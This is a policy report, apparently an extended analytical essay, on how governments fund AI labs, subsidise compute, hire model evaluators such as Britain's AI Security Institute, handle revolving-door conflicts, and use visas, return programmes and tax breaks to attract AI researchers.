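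Applicants had to propose a method that could improve an important measure, such as data efficiency or energy use, at least tenfold. SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) names eight of the teams, including Aionic Labs, Paradigma, After Labs and Weight Space Labs. Some are building world models for robots. Others work on systems that keep learning as they are used, AI that designs industrial equipment, or automating scientific discovery. One project trains a model on the parameters of other neural networks, instead of text or images, to try to make language models much more efficient.

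The reasoning is that a small budget is not enough to overtake labs that started years earlier. Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's challenges, says that Europe would end up "five years behind" if it copied what the leading labs did five years ago. Several founders used to work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Hugging Face, so the scheme has attracted some people with relevant experience, though SPRIND does not say how many or what their roles were.

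In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth up to $300 million each over four years. That is about €263 million at the exchange rate of July 2026, more than twice what SPRIND will spend on all ten teams. One year of such a package would cost about €66 million, two and a half times what a winning team can receive in two years.

The grants are also small beside the price of compute. At €2 per chip-hour, a team that spent all €26.5 million on compute and nothing on salaries would get 13.25 million chip-hours, slightly less than one month on 20,000 chips. In the first stage, a team that spent €2 million of its €3 million on compute would get a million chip-hours, enough for about 54 exercises of the size that OpenRSI uses for pre-training small models.

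The jury will therefore make its first cut based on small experiments. Its members are experienced and include the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence and SAP's technology chief Philipp Herzig, but small trials can mislead, as the K2 Team found when it chose its training data. A method that looks ten times better in February 2027 may well lose most of its advantage at scale, and the jury may already have eliminated one that works only at scale.

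SPRIND calls the grants a launchpad. When the challenge ends in autumn 2028, SPRIND will help the three winners raise up to €1 billion each from public and private investors, but it has not promised to provide the money itself. The total could reach €3 billion, 24 times the cost of the challenge. Investors have already put up similar sums for well-known people. AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion in its first round, and in London Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence $650 million. None of the ten teams had finished the first stage by early December 2026, so it is not yet clear whether a grant can help less famous founders raise as much.

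### South Korea's tournament

South Korea is also running a contest that eliminates teams, but for large models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the AI arm of the games company NC, and Upstage, to develop a "sovereign" foundation model. The programme reportedly costs about ₩530 billion, then nearly $400 million. The ministry provides chips and data, reviews the teams about every six months and aims to narrow them to two. It asked for models that perform at least 95 per cent as well as the world's best.

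Under the programme, the ministry offered to match what a team spends on bringing in researchers based abroad, including salaries and research costs, at about ₩2 billion (around $1.4 million) a year. With the team's own half, that would cover two or three people on ordinary pay at a frontier lab. The companies employ the recruits and can offer them shares. Most of the programme's money goes on machines, and the recruitment help is far too small to bring home a Korean star from OpenAI.

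The teams had to train their own models from scratch. At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC. Naver had used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen model with its parameters already trained, which the ministry considered a breach of the independence rule. Upstage was publicly accused of deriving its model from a Chinese one and responded by showing its training records. In February the ministry added a start-up, Motif Technologies, as a fourth competitor.

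The rule against borrowed components makes sense if the aim is to train people, because a team that starts with someone else's parameters skips the decisions about data, design and failed runs that make pre-training experience valuable. But borrowing an open component is normal engineering, and a strict rule can remove a capable team such as Naver, which was one of the few Korean companies with years of experience in large language models.

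Early in the programme, LG submitted a model with 236 billion parameters, SK Telecom one with 519 billion and Upstage one with about 100 billion, and all three companies published their models for download. The programme does not fully explain Korea's third place in the count of notable models for 2025, because LG made most of the Korean ones and had been building its EXAONE models for years before the money arrived.

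The programme may not help companies keep their researchers. Upstage's difficulty in raising money shows that state support has not solved the main problem of a small Korean employer. The support might even make it harder for Upstage to recruit for a while, since joining a team that could lose its chips at the next six-monthly review is risky.

### American science grants

The United States does not need to pay for a national frontier lab, and its grants go mainly to open models and to the use of AI in science. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia promised $152 million, including $75 million from the NSF, to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute employs the researchers and publishes its Olmo models with the training data and code, so anyone can study how they were made. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, had up to 32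 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as the largest *K2-Horizon* model.

The grant provides about $30 million a year for five years, less than half the yearly cost of a four-year, $300 million pay package from Meta. But it supports a laboratory that has long done open work, and scientists can inspect Olmo in ways they cannot inspect ChatGPT.

The NSF has also moved away from its usual modest grants to university professors for particular projects. In December 2025 it announced Tech Labs, a programme that offers $10 million to $50 million a year to each full-time research team working outside the usual university structure. Long grants to a group of people suit AI research better than project grants, because a plan written two years in advance is likely to be obsolete. A team could also hire engineers on proper salaries, whereas a professor usually has to rely on students.

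US public science money was shifting towards AI, but Congress resisted cutting other research to pay for it. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's 2026 budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, while protecting work on AI and quantum technology. In January 2026 Congress instead gave the agency about $8.75 billion. In November 2025 the president ordered the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for AI research, a project called the Genesis Mission. The department announced more than $320 million for it in December.

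### State shareholdings

When a government buys shares in a company, the company can pay researchers the usual salary and equity, and the state recovers some of the money if the company does well. The risks are that officials choose badly, or that other investors and customers worry about government interference.

China uses public money to fund AI laboratories more than any other country does. In January 2025 it set up a national fund of about ¥60 billion ($8 billion) to invest in AI companies. In March 2025 investment bodies from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of about ¥1.8 billion ($250 million) into Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, which are among the stronger models that outsiders can download. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave its state shareholders a market price for their stakes and its staff a way to sell their shares.

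State equity played a much smaller role at DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund financed DeepSeek when it built V3 and R1, the models that made it well known. Moonshot AI grew with money from technology companies and venture investors, including Alibaba. Any state fund that buys into either company is investing in a team that was assembled without its money and has already proved itself. The investment may help the company keep its researchers by raising the value of their shares.

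Britain announced a Sovereign AI Unit in January 2025 and set aside up to £500 million for it that June. The unit can invest in British companies, give researchers access to compute and data, and form partnerships with them. The government chose a venture capitalist, James Wise, as its chair. Its budget, about $670 million, is smaller than the first funding round of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. The unit may help younger firms that investors have not noticed yet, but it will take several years to find out because the firms need time to train models and find customers.

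Canada has concentrated its support on one company, Cohere. In December 2024 the government promised Cohere up to C$240 million towards a data centre, and in October 2026 it backed the company's C$7 billion funding round. Cohere hires and pays its own researchers and owns its models. The support therefore helps Cohere compete for Canadian researchers, but it leaves the country heavily dependent on one firm's success.

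A government can also invest in a company that operates a supercomputer. Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026) reports that Denmark's state investment fund, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the IT company Netcompany are shareholders in DCAI, which operates the Danish AI supercomputer Gefion. The investment is meant to give businesses and public institutions wider access to it. DCAI needs people who can run a cluster, and its customers employ the people who train models on it, so the state helps many employers without having to choose among them.

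### Subsidised compute

Free compute can raise researchers' pay in two ways. A firm that no longer has to pay for chips can spend more on staff, and its researchers' ideas become worth more because they apply to more compute. The effect on pay is modest at the usual size of these schemes. In the pay model, a researcher's ideas are worth €50,000 a year to a firm with €50 million of compute, and €100,000 if public money doubles that compute.

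Researchers have already trained useful models on public supercomputers. In 2022 an international group of volunteers, coordinated by Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French state supercomputer with machine time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but performed less well. Mistral used Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for its first model in 2023. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model with up to 70 billion parameters, in September 2025.

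None of these models matched the best of the time, but building them gave people experience. Mistral is the clearest success, because a small amount of public computing time helped it before it raised billions from investors. However, its founders had gained their experience at American firms and would probably have found chips elsewhere.

Since February 2024, Japan's economy ministry and its technology agency have paid part of the cost of compute for companies and universities that develop models, under a programme called GENIAC. The first round supported ten groups with about ¥8.4 billion (around $55 million). Preferred Networks used the subsidy to build a model with 100 billion parameters. Sakana AI was also supported in the first round, but it is only now starting to pre-train its own language models, so the subsidy evidently paid for other kinds of research there.

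In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a much larger plan, under which the government would provide about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) over five years to a new company backed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others. The company would build a model with a trillion parameters. Pooling engineers from several companies could create a team large enough to learn from large training runs. It would also move some of Japan's few experienced people from one Japanese employer to another, the effect Goolsbee warned about.

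Canada's AI Compute Access Fund divides its money into many small awards. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reports that an extra C$700 million announced in November 2026 took the fund to C$1 billion. By then it had awarded more than C$118 million to 89 firms, an average of C$1.3 million each. At the price used above, the average award buys about 400,000 chip-hours, or fewer than 50 chips running for a year. The firms are mostly small companies that build and run AI products, and the amounts suit that work. The new phase pays more to firms that use computing owned and run in Canada, so part of the subsidy supports local cloud companies. The first new call, for health and life sciences, will do little for anyone who wants to learn pre-training.

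The EU is paying for much bigger machines. *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes LUMI-AI, which the French state-owned company Bull will build in Finland. An EU supercomputing body and six countries are sharing the cost. The cooling and the connections between the chips are European, but the chips come from AMD, which is also a founding funder of EFAI. AMD has a commercial reason to want European researchers to get used to its chips, since most AI software is written mainly for Nvidia's.

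Funding figures for the EU's planned "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, vary widely. BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) says the Commission is offering €10 billion for seven of them. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the same call at €30 billion, with only about €1 billion committed. The figures are compatible if €30 billion is the total investment the EU hopes for, €10 billion the public part, and €1 billion the amount already committed.

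One gigafactory could supply almost 900 million chip-hours a year, nearly nine times EFAI's allowance. That would be enough for European researchers to do full-size training runs regularly, if the operators reserved long blocks of time for them instead of renting out every chip to businesses. The call for bids opened only in July 2026, and EFAI is due to start work by the middle of 2027, so its first recruits will probably have to rely on Europe's existing, smaller public machines.

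## Governments hiring researchers onto their own payroll

Even a government that trains no models needs staff who can evaluate models trained by others, but few of these jobs require experience with a full-scale pre-training run.

### What governments need the expertise for

Testing a model before its release is difficult because a failed test can have more than one explanation. If a government tests whether a new model can break into a bank's software and the attempt fails, the model may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. Someone who has post-trained models can often tell which, and can train the model a little further to find out what a determined attacker could get it to do.

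People who write rules need the same knowledge. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Officials had to decide whether computing spent on failed runs or on generating training data counts towards the total, and a careless answer would let developers restructure their training to stay under the threshold. Officials who buy AI systems have to judge sellers' test scores, which can rise for mundane reasons. The K2 Team's model, for example, scored higher because it stopped sending malformed requests.

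In June 2026 the White House told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that will scan software for weaknesses, check the findings and decide which repairs go out first, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon is a non-profit that places technical specialists in federal offices.

Outside evaluators such as METR can do some of this work. But the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that only the government can fully assess models for national security. The argument is strongest where an assessment depends on secret information. An outsider can test whether a model writes malicious code, but can't compare the result with what intelligence agencies know about hostile states.

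### How civil-service pay works, and the ways round it

Civil services usually set pay by the grade of the job rather than by who holds it. This discourages favouritism and keeps costs predictable, but it stops managers from raising an offer when a candidate has a better one. The America First Policy Institute puts the top of the American federal scales at around $250,000, roughly a cabinet secretary's salary. Most federal civil servants are on a scale that ends below $200,000, about a fifth of what ordinary researchers earn at frontier labs.

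A federal agency can instead borrow staff from a university, state government or non-profit under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. They stay on their home employer's payroll, and the agency may repay the employer, so they can earn more than the civil servants they work with. The law doesn't cover staff of ordinary companies, where most frontier researchers work. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research institute LawAI, recommends changing the law or creating a new power so that agencies can borrow company staff too.

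Fellowships run by outside bodies, such as Horizon's, work in a similar way. Governments can also hire for fixed terms, which makes a low salary easier to accept because it lasts only a year or two. Raising the pay limit is the most direct answer. *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a separate pay scale for AI staff in national security, free of the usual caps. That would help, though legislators are unlikely to accept a scale that matches pay at a frontier lab.

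### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has gone furthest in building a specialist employer inside government. It announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 at an earlier count.

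The AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its researchers' pay outside the framework for other government digital staff. It adds a "technical allowance" to a base salary close to civil-service levels. The salary bands below come from *Misuse Red Team*, AISI's 2026 advertisement for researchers who try to defeat models' safeguards.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
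| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the most senior level, the allowance makes up almost half the salary. AISI also pays 28.97 per cent of base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 there. Salary and pension together come to roughly £167,000 ($223,000), less than a quarter of ordinary pay at a frontier lab.

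AISI's pay scale stops just short of £150,000, probably because for years a British public body needed a Treasury minister's approval to pay anyone that much or more. Lack of money does not explain the ceiling. A hundred researchers on the highest salary would cost £16.7 million a year with pensions, a quarter of AISI's budget, though the budget also has to cover policy staff, operations and research grants.

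AISI attracts people in other ways. Its staff can test unreleased models from several competing labs, which hardly anyone inside a single lab can do. They have priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, and they can publish their work and present their findings directly to ministers. The institute also considers applicants of any nationality, which matters because many researchers in the field work abroad.

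Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) came from frontier labs. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, once led OpenAI's governance team and became vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Less senior staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but AISI doesn't say how many. The lower pay bands would suit a new PhD graduate much better than someone giving up shares in a lab.

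The institute has changed directors more often than is ideal. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director, and by the end of November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors.

### The American evaluators

The United States founded a similar institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, about a ninth of AISI's current annual budget. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and has examined foreign models such as DeepSeek V4.

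Its future became uncertain in June 2026, when a presidential order gave its parent agency only a consulting role in a new secret test of models' hacking abilities. The order let the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying service, decide which models count as the most sensitive. Horizon reports that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian body to do the evaluations. By August the NSA had a key role in the voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director would not name the companies taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

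This affects recruitment as well as policy. A researcher at a spy agency needs a security clearance and can publish little, so the NSA can't offer the freedom that helps AISI make up for its lower pay. Anyone considering CAISI has to wonder whether the job will still exist in two years. The US government closed 18F, an in-house team of software specialists, in March 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

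### Tech Force and the reserve

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, launched the US Tech Force in December 2025. It planned to bring in about 1,000 technologists on two-year contracts at $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. Most would be early in their careers, and some would be experienced managers on leave from companies.

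By May 2026 agencies had hired about 200 people through the scheme, but only ten had begun work. The number at work rose to 60 in June and to about 500 in mid-November, half the target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). At the average pace since May, it would reach 1,000 around the middle of 2027. An Energy Department official blamed the slow start on lengthy onboarding procedures. Another official wrote that federal law's preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency temporarily put him on leave.

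Even half the target is a large intake by past standards. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps took in 70 fellows in 2024. But the government has also been losing technical staff. More than a thousand people have left its main cybersecurity agency, twice as many as Tech Force has put to work in total. Early-career programmers can modernise government software, but few will be able to evaluate a frontier model.

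Two years may also be too short. A newcomer who spends six months learning an agency's systems has only 18 months left to use that knowledge. A bill in the House of Representatives would give fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

The administration wants experts it can call on in emergencies without hiring them full-time. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days from June to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. On 1 December OPM published a draft recruitment website by mistake and quickly removed it. Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) reports that volunteers would keep their jobs and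 advise the Defense Department during emergencies.

The reserve avoids the pay problem because employers would keep paying their staff, but its eligibility rules will exclude many capable people. Applicants must be US citizens with security clearances, and only about a third of US-based authors at leading conferences took their first degree in the United States, though some of the rest have become citizens. Small Wars Journal (2026) also predicts problems with slow clearances and employers' intellectual property. The reserve had no members as of early December, so nobody knows how quickly it could respond.

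### The European AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office in early 2024 to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office planned a staff of more than 140 and had about 125 a year later. Many of them are lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who can test a model is much smaller. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers, which makes the shortage more serious, because a company facing a large fine will hire good experts to dispute the evidence.

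The office hires many specialists as contract agents, who can normally stay for no more than six years and whose basic pay starts at around €4,000 a month. In late 2024 it advertised a lead scientific adviser post at roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month. The top of that range is €180,000 a year, slightly more than AISI's top salary, and EU staff pay a separate EU income tax that is usually lower than national rates.

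The European Commission's AI Office can normally recruit only EU citizens, which rules out most British and Swiss researchers, although London and Zurich have some of Europe's strongest teams. The Commission has tried to compensate by using contractors, and in 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help with evaluating models. Contractors can be hired quickly, but they take what they learn with them when they leave, and the office still needs staff who can judge their work.

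### The revolving door

Researchers who move from a lab to a government institute and later back to a lab bring the state knowledge it would struggle to get any other way, but that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A tester who left a lab in 2023 has never trained anything like the models of 2026. An institute that kept the same people for a decade might therefore fall behind, though few researchers would stay that long at a fifth of the market rate.

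One objection is that a government tester who hopes to work for a lab has a reason to go easy on it. Elizabeth Kelly ran the U.S. AI Safety Institute when it agreed in August 2024 to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI. She left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. There is no sign that this affected any test, but outsiders have no good way to check because the institute did not publish all its findings.

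Research on other regulators gives mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents were of lower quality. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that lawyers at the American stock-market regulator who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally been tougher in court. This was probably because winning cases showed future employers their skill.

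A model tester's position has something in common with both the lawyer's and the examiner's. Labs pay well for people who can defeat safeguards, so finding a serious flaw improves a tester's job prospects, as a courtroom victory does for a lawyer. But the lab also cares how bluntly the tester describes the flaw to ministers or the public, and much of that happens in private, like an examiner's decision. Testers are therefore probably more tempted to soften their reports than to test less thoroughly.

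Secondees, who work for the government while still employed by a firm, have a more direct conflict of interest. According to Small Wars Journal, the NSA hosts Anthropic engineers with security clearances, who help evaluate and secure commercial models. Tech Force has 29 partner companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to ClearanceJobs' *200k salaries and national impact* (2026). Outside funding can raise similar concerns. Politico reported in 2023 that the main funder of Horizon's fellowships had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

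The officials planning the reserve say that volunteers will never advise on matters tied to their own employers, but this would not rule out every conflict of interest. If an Anthropic researcher advises the Defense Department on an OpenAI model, the advice may decide which company wins a contract. General advice on AI rules could also change the value of the researcher's shares. American law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances or their employer's, unless they get a waiver, and OPM is still working out how to apply such rules to the reserve. Dan Meyer, a lawyer whom Dagens quotes, says of unpaid advisers that "it has been tried, and it has been difficult".

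Other safeguards apply after people leave. Former American officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally. British civil servants may need permission to take a new job for up to two years after leaving, and EU staff must report new jobs for the same period. When Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, the committee that vetted such jobs told him not to lobby the government on their behalf. Separately, the AI Act requires the independent experts who advise the AI Office to have no ties to developers.

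Most of these rules deal with lobbying, which is a small part of what a researcher could do for a lab. A former tester can follow them all and still show a new employer how the government's tests work, or draw on what they know about a rival's unreleased model. Confidentiality agreements cover some of this, but a former tester will still remember which methods worked.

Banning researchers from joining any lab they had tested would be safer, but it would make hiring much harder. Someone who could earn $1 million a year already gives up about $1.6 million by spending two years at AISI on its top salary, and a year's unpaid wait afterwards would add another $1 million. AISI could pay people during the wait, which would cost £2.9 million a year, or about 4 per cent of its budget, if 20 researchers left each year on the top salary. They would still lose about $800,000 each compared with starting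 at a lab straight away, so some would probably never apply.

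## Visas, return programmes, taxes and limits on leaving

Governments can also compete for researchers without employing them or funding their employers. They decide who may enter, whom to pay to return, how much tax newcomers owe and, in some countries, who may leave. These rules cost far less than a laboratory, but they are poorly targeted because they apply to thousands of other skilled workers as well as the few frontier researchers.

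### The price of an American visa

American technology firms rely on the H-1B, a skilled-worker visa that the employer must request. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year, 20,000 of them reserved for people with advanced degrees. Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, puts the fees that employers used to pay at $2,000 to $5,000. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) added $100,000 for each new petition from 21 September 2025.

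Exemptions removed much of the H-1B fee's effect, and few employers have paid it. The University of Hawaii at Manoa's *Presidential Proclamation* (2025) confirms that the fee does not cover extensions of existing visas, although Interface describes it as doing so. It also generally does not apply to foreign students already in the United States, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs.

Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it against a challenge from the US Chamber of Commerce. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, ruling that it was a tax Congress had never authorised, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling during the government's appeal. By late August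 the government was not enforcing the fee, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). President Trump has extended the order imposing the fee to September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), so it could come back into force if the government wins its appeal.

The administration is also preparing a replacement for the 2025 fee on a different legal basis. The Department of Homeland Security's proposal, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) estimates that this would raise $8.8 billion a year, assuming employers still fill all 85,000 places. Unlike the 2025 fee, this one would apply to workers already in the country, according to the law-firm note *DHS Proposes New $103,265 H-1B Fee*. A start-up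 would therefore have to pay it to keep a foreign student who had just finished a Stanford doctorate. Universities and non-profit or government research bodies would not pay, reports McKenzie of the American Institute of Physics. Public comments closed in September 2026, and the fee cannot take effect until the department issues a final rule.

Frontier labs could easily afford either fee. Anthropic spends about $107,000 per worker per month, which is more than the proposed fee. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee would add 3.4 per cent to a salary of $1 million and 17 per cent to one of $200,000. It would therefore favour the richest employers over the start-ups that compete with them for graduates. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas*, reports the department's estimate that the fee would seriously harm 76 per cent of small businesses, presumably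 meaning those that use the programme.

Well-known researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa instead of an H-1B. The O-1 is for people of extraordinary ability, has no annual cap, and is exempt from both fees. Recent changes to the H-1B lottery also help well-paid applicants, since a job at the highest of four wage levels now gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one.

The best evidence on H-1B limits comes from earlier restrictions. Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) studies American multinationals after Congress let the annual cap fall sharply in 2004. Firms that depended heavily on the visa hired roughly 0.4 more people at their foreign offices for each visa they failed to get, especially in China, India and Canada. Small firms have fewer foreign offices where they can hire instead. *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your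 High-Skilled Labor* (2022), by Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner, compares similar start-ups that had entered the H-1B lottery. Those that won more visas were more likely to raise further money, and they produced more patents. Because a lottery decided who got the visas, this is strong evidence that the workers caused these gains.

Student visas may matter more for frontier research in the long run. Sheehan and Zhuang studied Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States, most of whom first came as students. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 per cent in a year and those of Chinese students by 26 per cent. If the falls last, American labs will notice them in the early 2030s, when the missing students would have finished their doctorates.

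### Schemes to attract scientists elsewhere

China opened its K visa on 1 October 2025, ten days after the American fee took effect, though it had announced the visa in August. The visa is for young science and technology graduates, who don't need an invitation from an employer or host. Chinese social media users reacted with hostility, asking why the government wanted foreign graduates when urban youth unemployment was nearly 20%.

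China had few foreign AI researchers when it introduced the K visa. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 figures, only about 2 per cent of NeurIPS authors were working in China after a first degree elsewhere, and some of those are surely Chinese citizens who studied abroad. The visa makes it easier to look for a job but offers no money, and the news agency IANS reported in 2026 that China was still struggling to attract foreign AI specialists.

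Britain, Canada and the EU have all offered money to attract researchers since the spring of 2025. Britain's Global Talent Fund has £54 million to bring in 60 to 80 researchers, including team members as well as leaders. For 70 people over five years, that is about £154,000 each a year, close to the top salary at the AI Security Institute, but it also has to cover research and relocation costs. Canada's November 2025 budget set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, with some of the money spread over 13 years. The EU's Choose Europe for Science has €500 million for 2025 to 2027, less than twice the largest package Meta reportedly offered. All three programmes are aimed mainly at universities and cover every science, so they could attract good AI professors but hardly anyone who decides how to train a frontier model.

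An earlier Canadian scheme shows how much demand there can be for a simple permit. In July 2023 Canada offered work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, without requiring a job offer, and received the maximum of 10,000 applications within two days. Many applicants probably stayed in the United States, though, because applying gave them a fallback without committing them to move.

Interface's data can't show whether any of these measures worked. The data end in September 2025, the month the H-1B fee began, so the net movement of AI workers from the United States to Europe must have started for other reasons. Interface also reports that the share of US workers switching to jobs abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025, and most of that period came before the change of government in Washington.

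A country's announcements can be a poor guide to how many work visas it issues. France hosted the launch of Choose Europe for Science in May 2025, but provisional figures show that it issued 15.9 per cent fewer visas to salaried workers that year. Visas in a category for skills and talent, which includes scientists, rose by only 1.4 per cent. Interface blames French firms' lack of finance more than the visa rules. The visa figures cover all kinds of workers and leave out EU citizens, who need no visa, so they do not show whether France gained or lost frontier researchers.

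### Paying researchers to come back

China runs the largest return programmes, state schemes that pay researchers working abroad to come home. It began the Thousand Talents Plan for established scientists in 2008 and soon added a Young Thousand Talents scheme for those under 40. Its recipients had to return full-time and received a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan, plus 1 million to 3 million yuan for research. Many of them had finished their doctorates only a few years earlier.

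In *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (*Science*, 2023), Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang found that the young scheme recruited good scientists but missed the very best. They compared people in the early cohorts who had accepted an offer with people who had turned one down, using their records up to that point. Those who accepted were strong researchers for their generation, but those who declined had generally published more as leaders of their own projects and were more likely to already have a faculty job and research grants abroad.

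A fixed offer is worth most to people with the weakest alternatives. Suppose a scheme offers 3 million yuan to everyone who qualifies. A researcher on a temporary contract abroad may gain a great deal by accepting, while one with a permanent post and a large laboratory may lose by it. Offering the same sum to more people won't make it more attractive to researchers with better alternatives, and if the government tailors each offer, it is again bidding against frontier labs.

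Shi and colleagues then compared the returnees with similar Chinese scientists who had stayed overseas, before and after the move. The returnees went on to publish roughly a quarter more papers. On most of the additional papers they were the last author, a position that many sciences reserve for the head of the research group. The gain was concentrated in fields that need costly equipment and large teams, such as biology, and larger budgets and teams accounted for most of it.

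This comparison is careful, but it is not an experiment. People who expected to do well in China were more likely to go, and some of them might have got their own laboratory abroad a year or two later. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that returnees need research resources at least as much as a bonus. Someone who pre-trains language models needs a large cluster and a team to run it, much as a biologist needs a laboratory and assistants. A return programme that pays a frontier researcher well but supplies only a few hundred chips would leave out what seems to have made the biologists productive.

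Beijing stopped publicising the Thousand Talents Plan after 2018, when American investigators began to treat membership as a warning sign. An American court convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of lying about his part in the plan, and he moved to a post in Shenzhen in 2025. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, overseen by the industry ministry, had been offering recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), usually with help to buy a home. Some of the posts are in sensitive fields such as semiconductors, and the programme does not publish its recruits' names.

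A bonus of that size is worth one or two years of an ordinary researcher's pay at a large Chinese AI company, according to 智能涌现's figures. It could easily persuade a chip engineer or a young professor to return, but it makes little difference to a researcher with an offer of 20 million yuan a year from ByteDance or Tencent. Private employers have clearly done more to bring such people home. Yang Zhilin, for example, came back and built Moonshot AI with investors' money.

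### Tax breaks for newcomers

Several European countries charge highly paid newcomers less income tax for a few years. The best study of such a scheme is *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (2014) by Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais, Emmanuel Saez and Esben Schultz. In 1991 Denmark began to let highly paid foreigners pay a flat rate of 25 to 30 per cent for three years, when the ordinary top rate was around 60 per cent or more. To qualify, they had to earn more than a threshold near the level of the top 1 per cent of earners. Kleven and colleagues compared the number of foreigners above the threshold with the number slightly below it.

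The number of foreigners paid above the threshold and the number paid just below it had grown at a similar pace before the reform. Afterwards, the number above the threshold doubled relative to the number just below it. Kleven and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.5 to 2, meaning that a 1 per cent rise in the share of pay left after tax increases the number of highly paid foreigners by 1.5 to 2 per cent.

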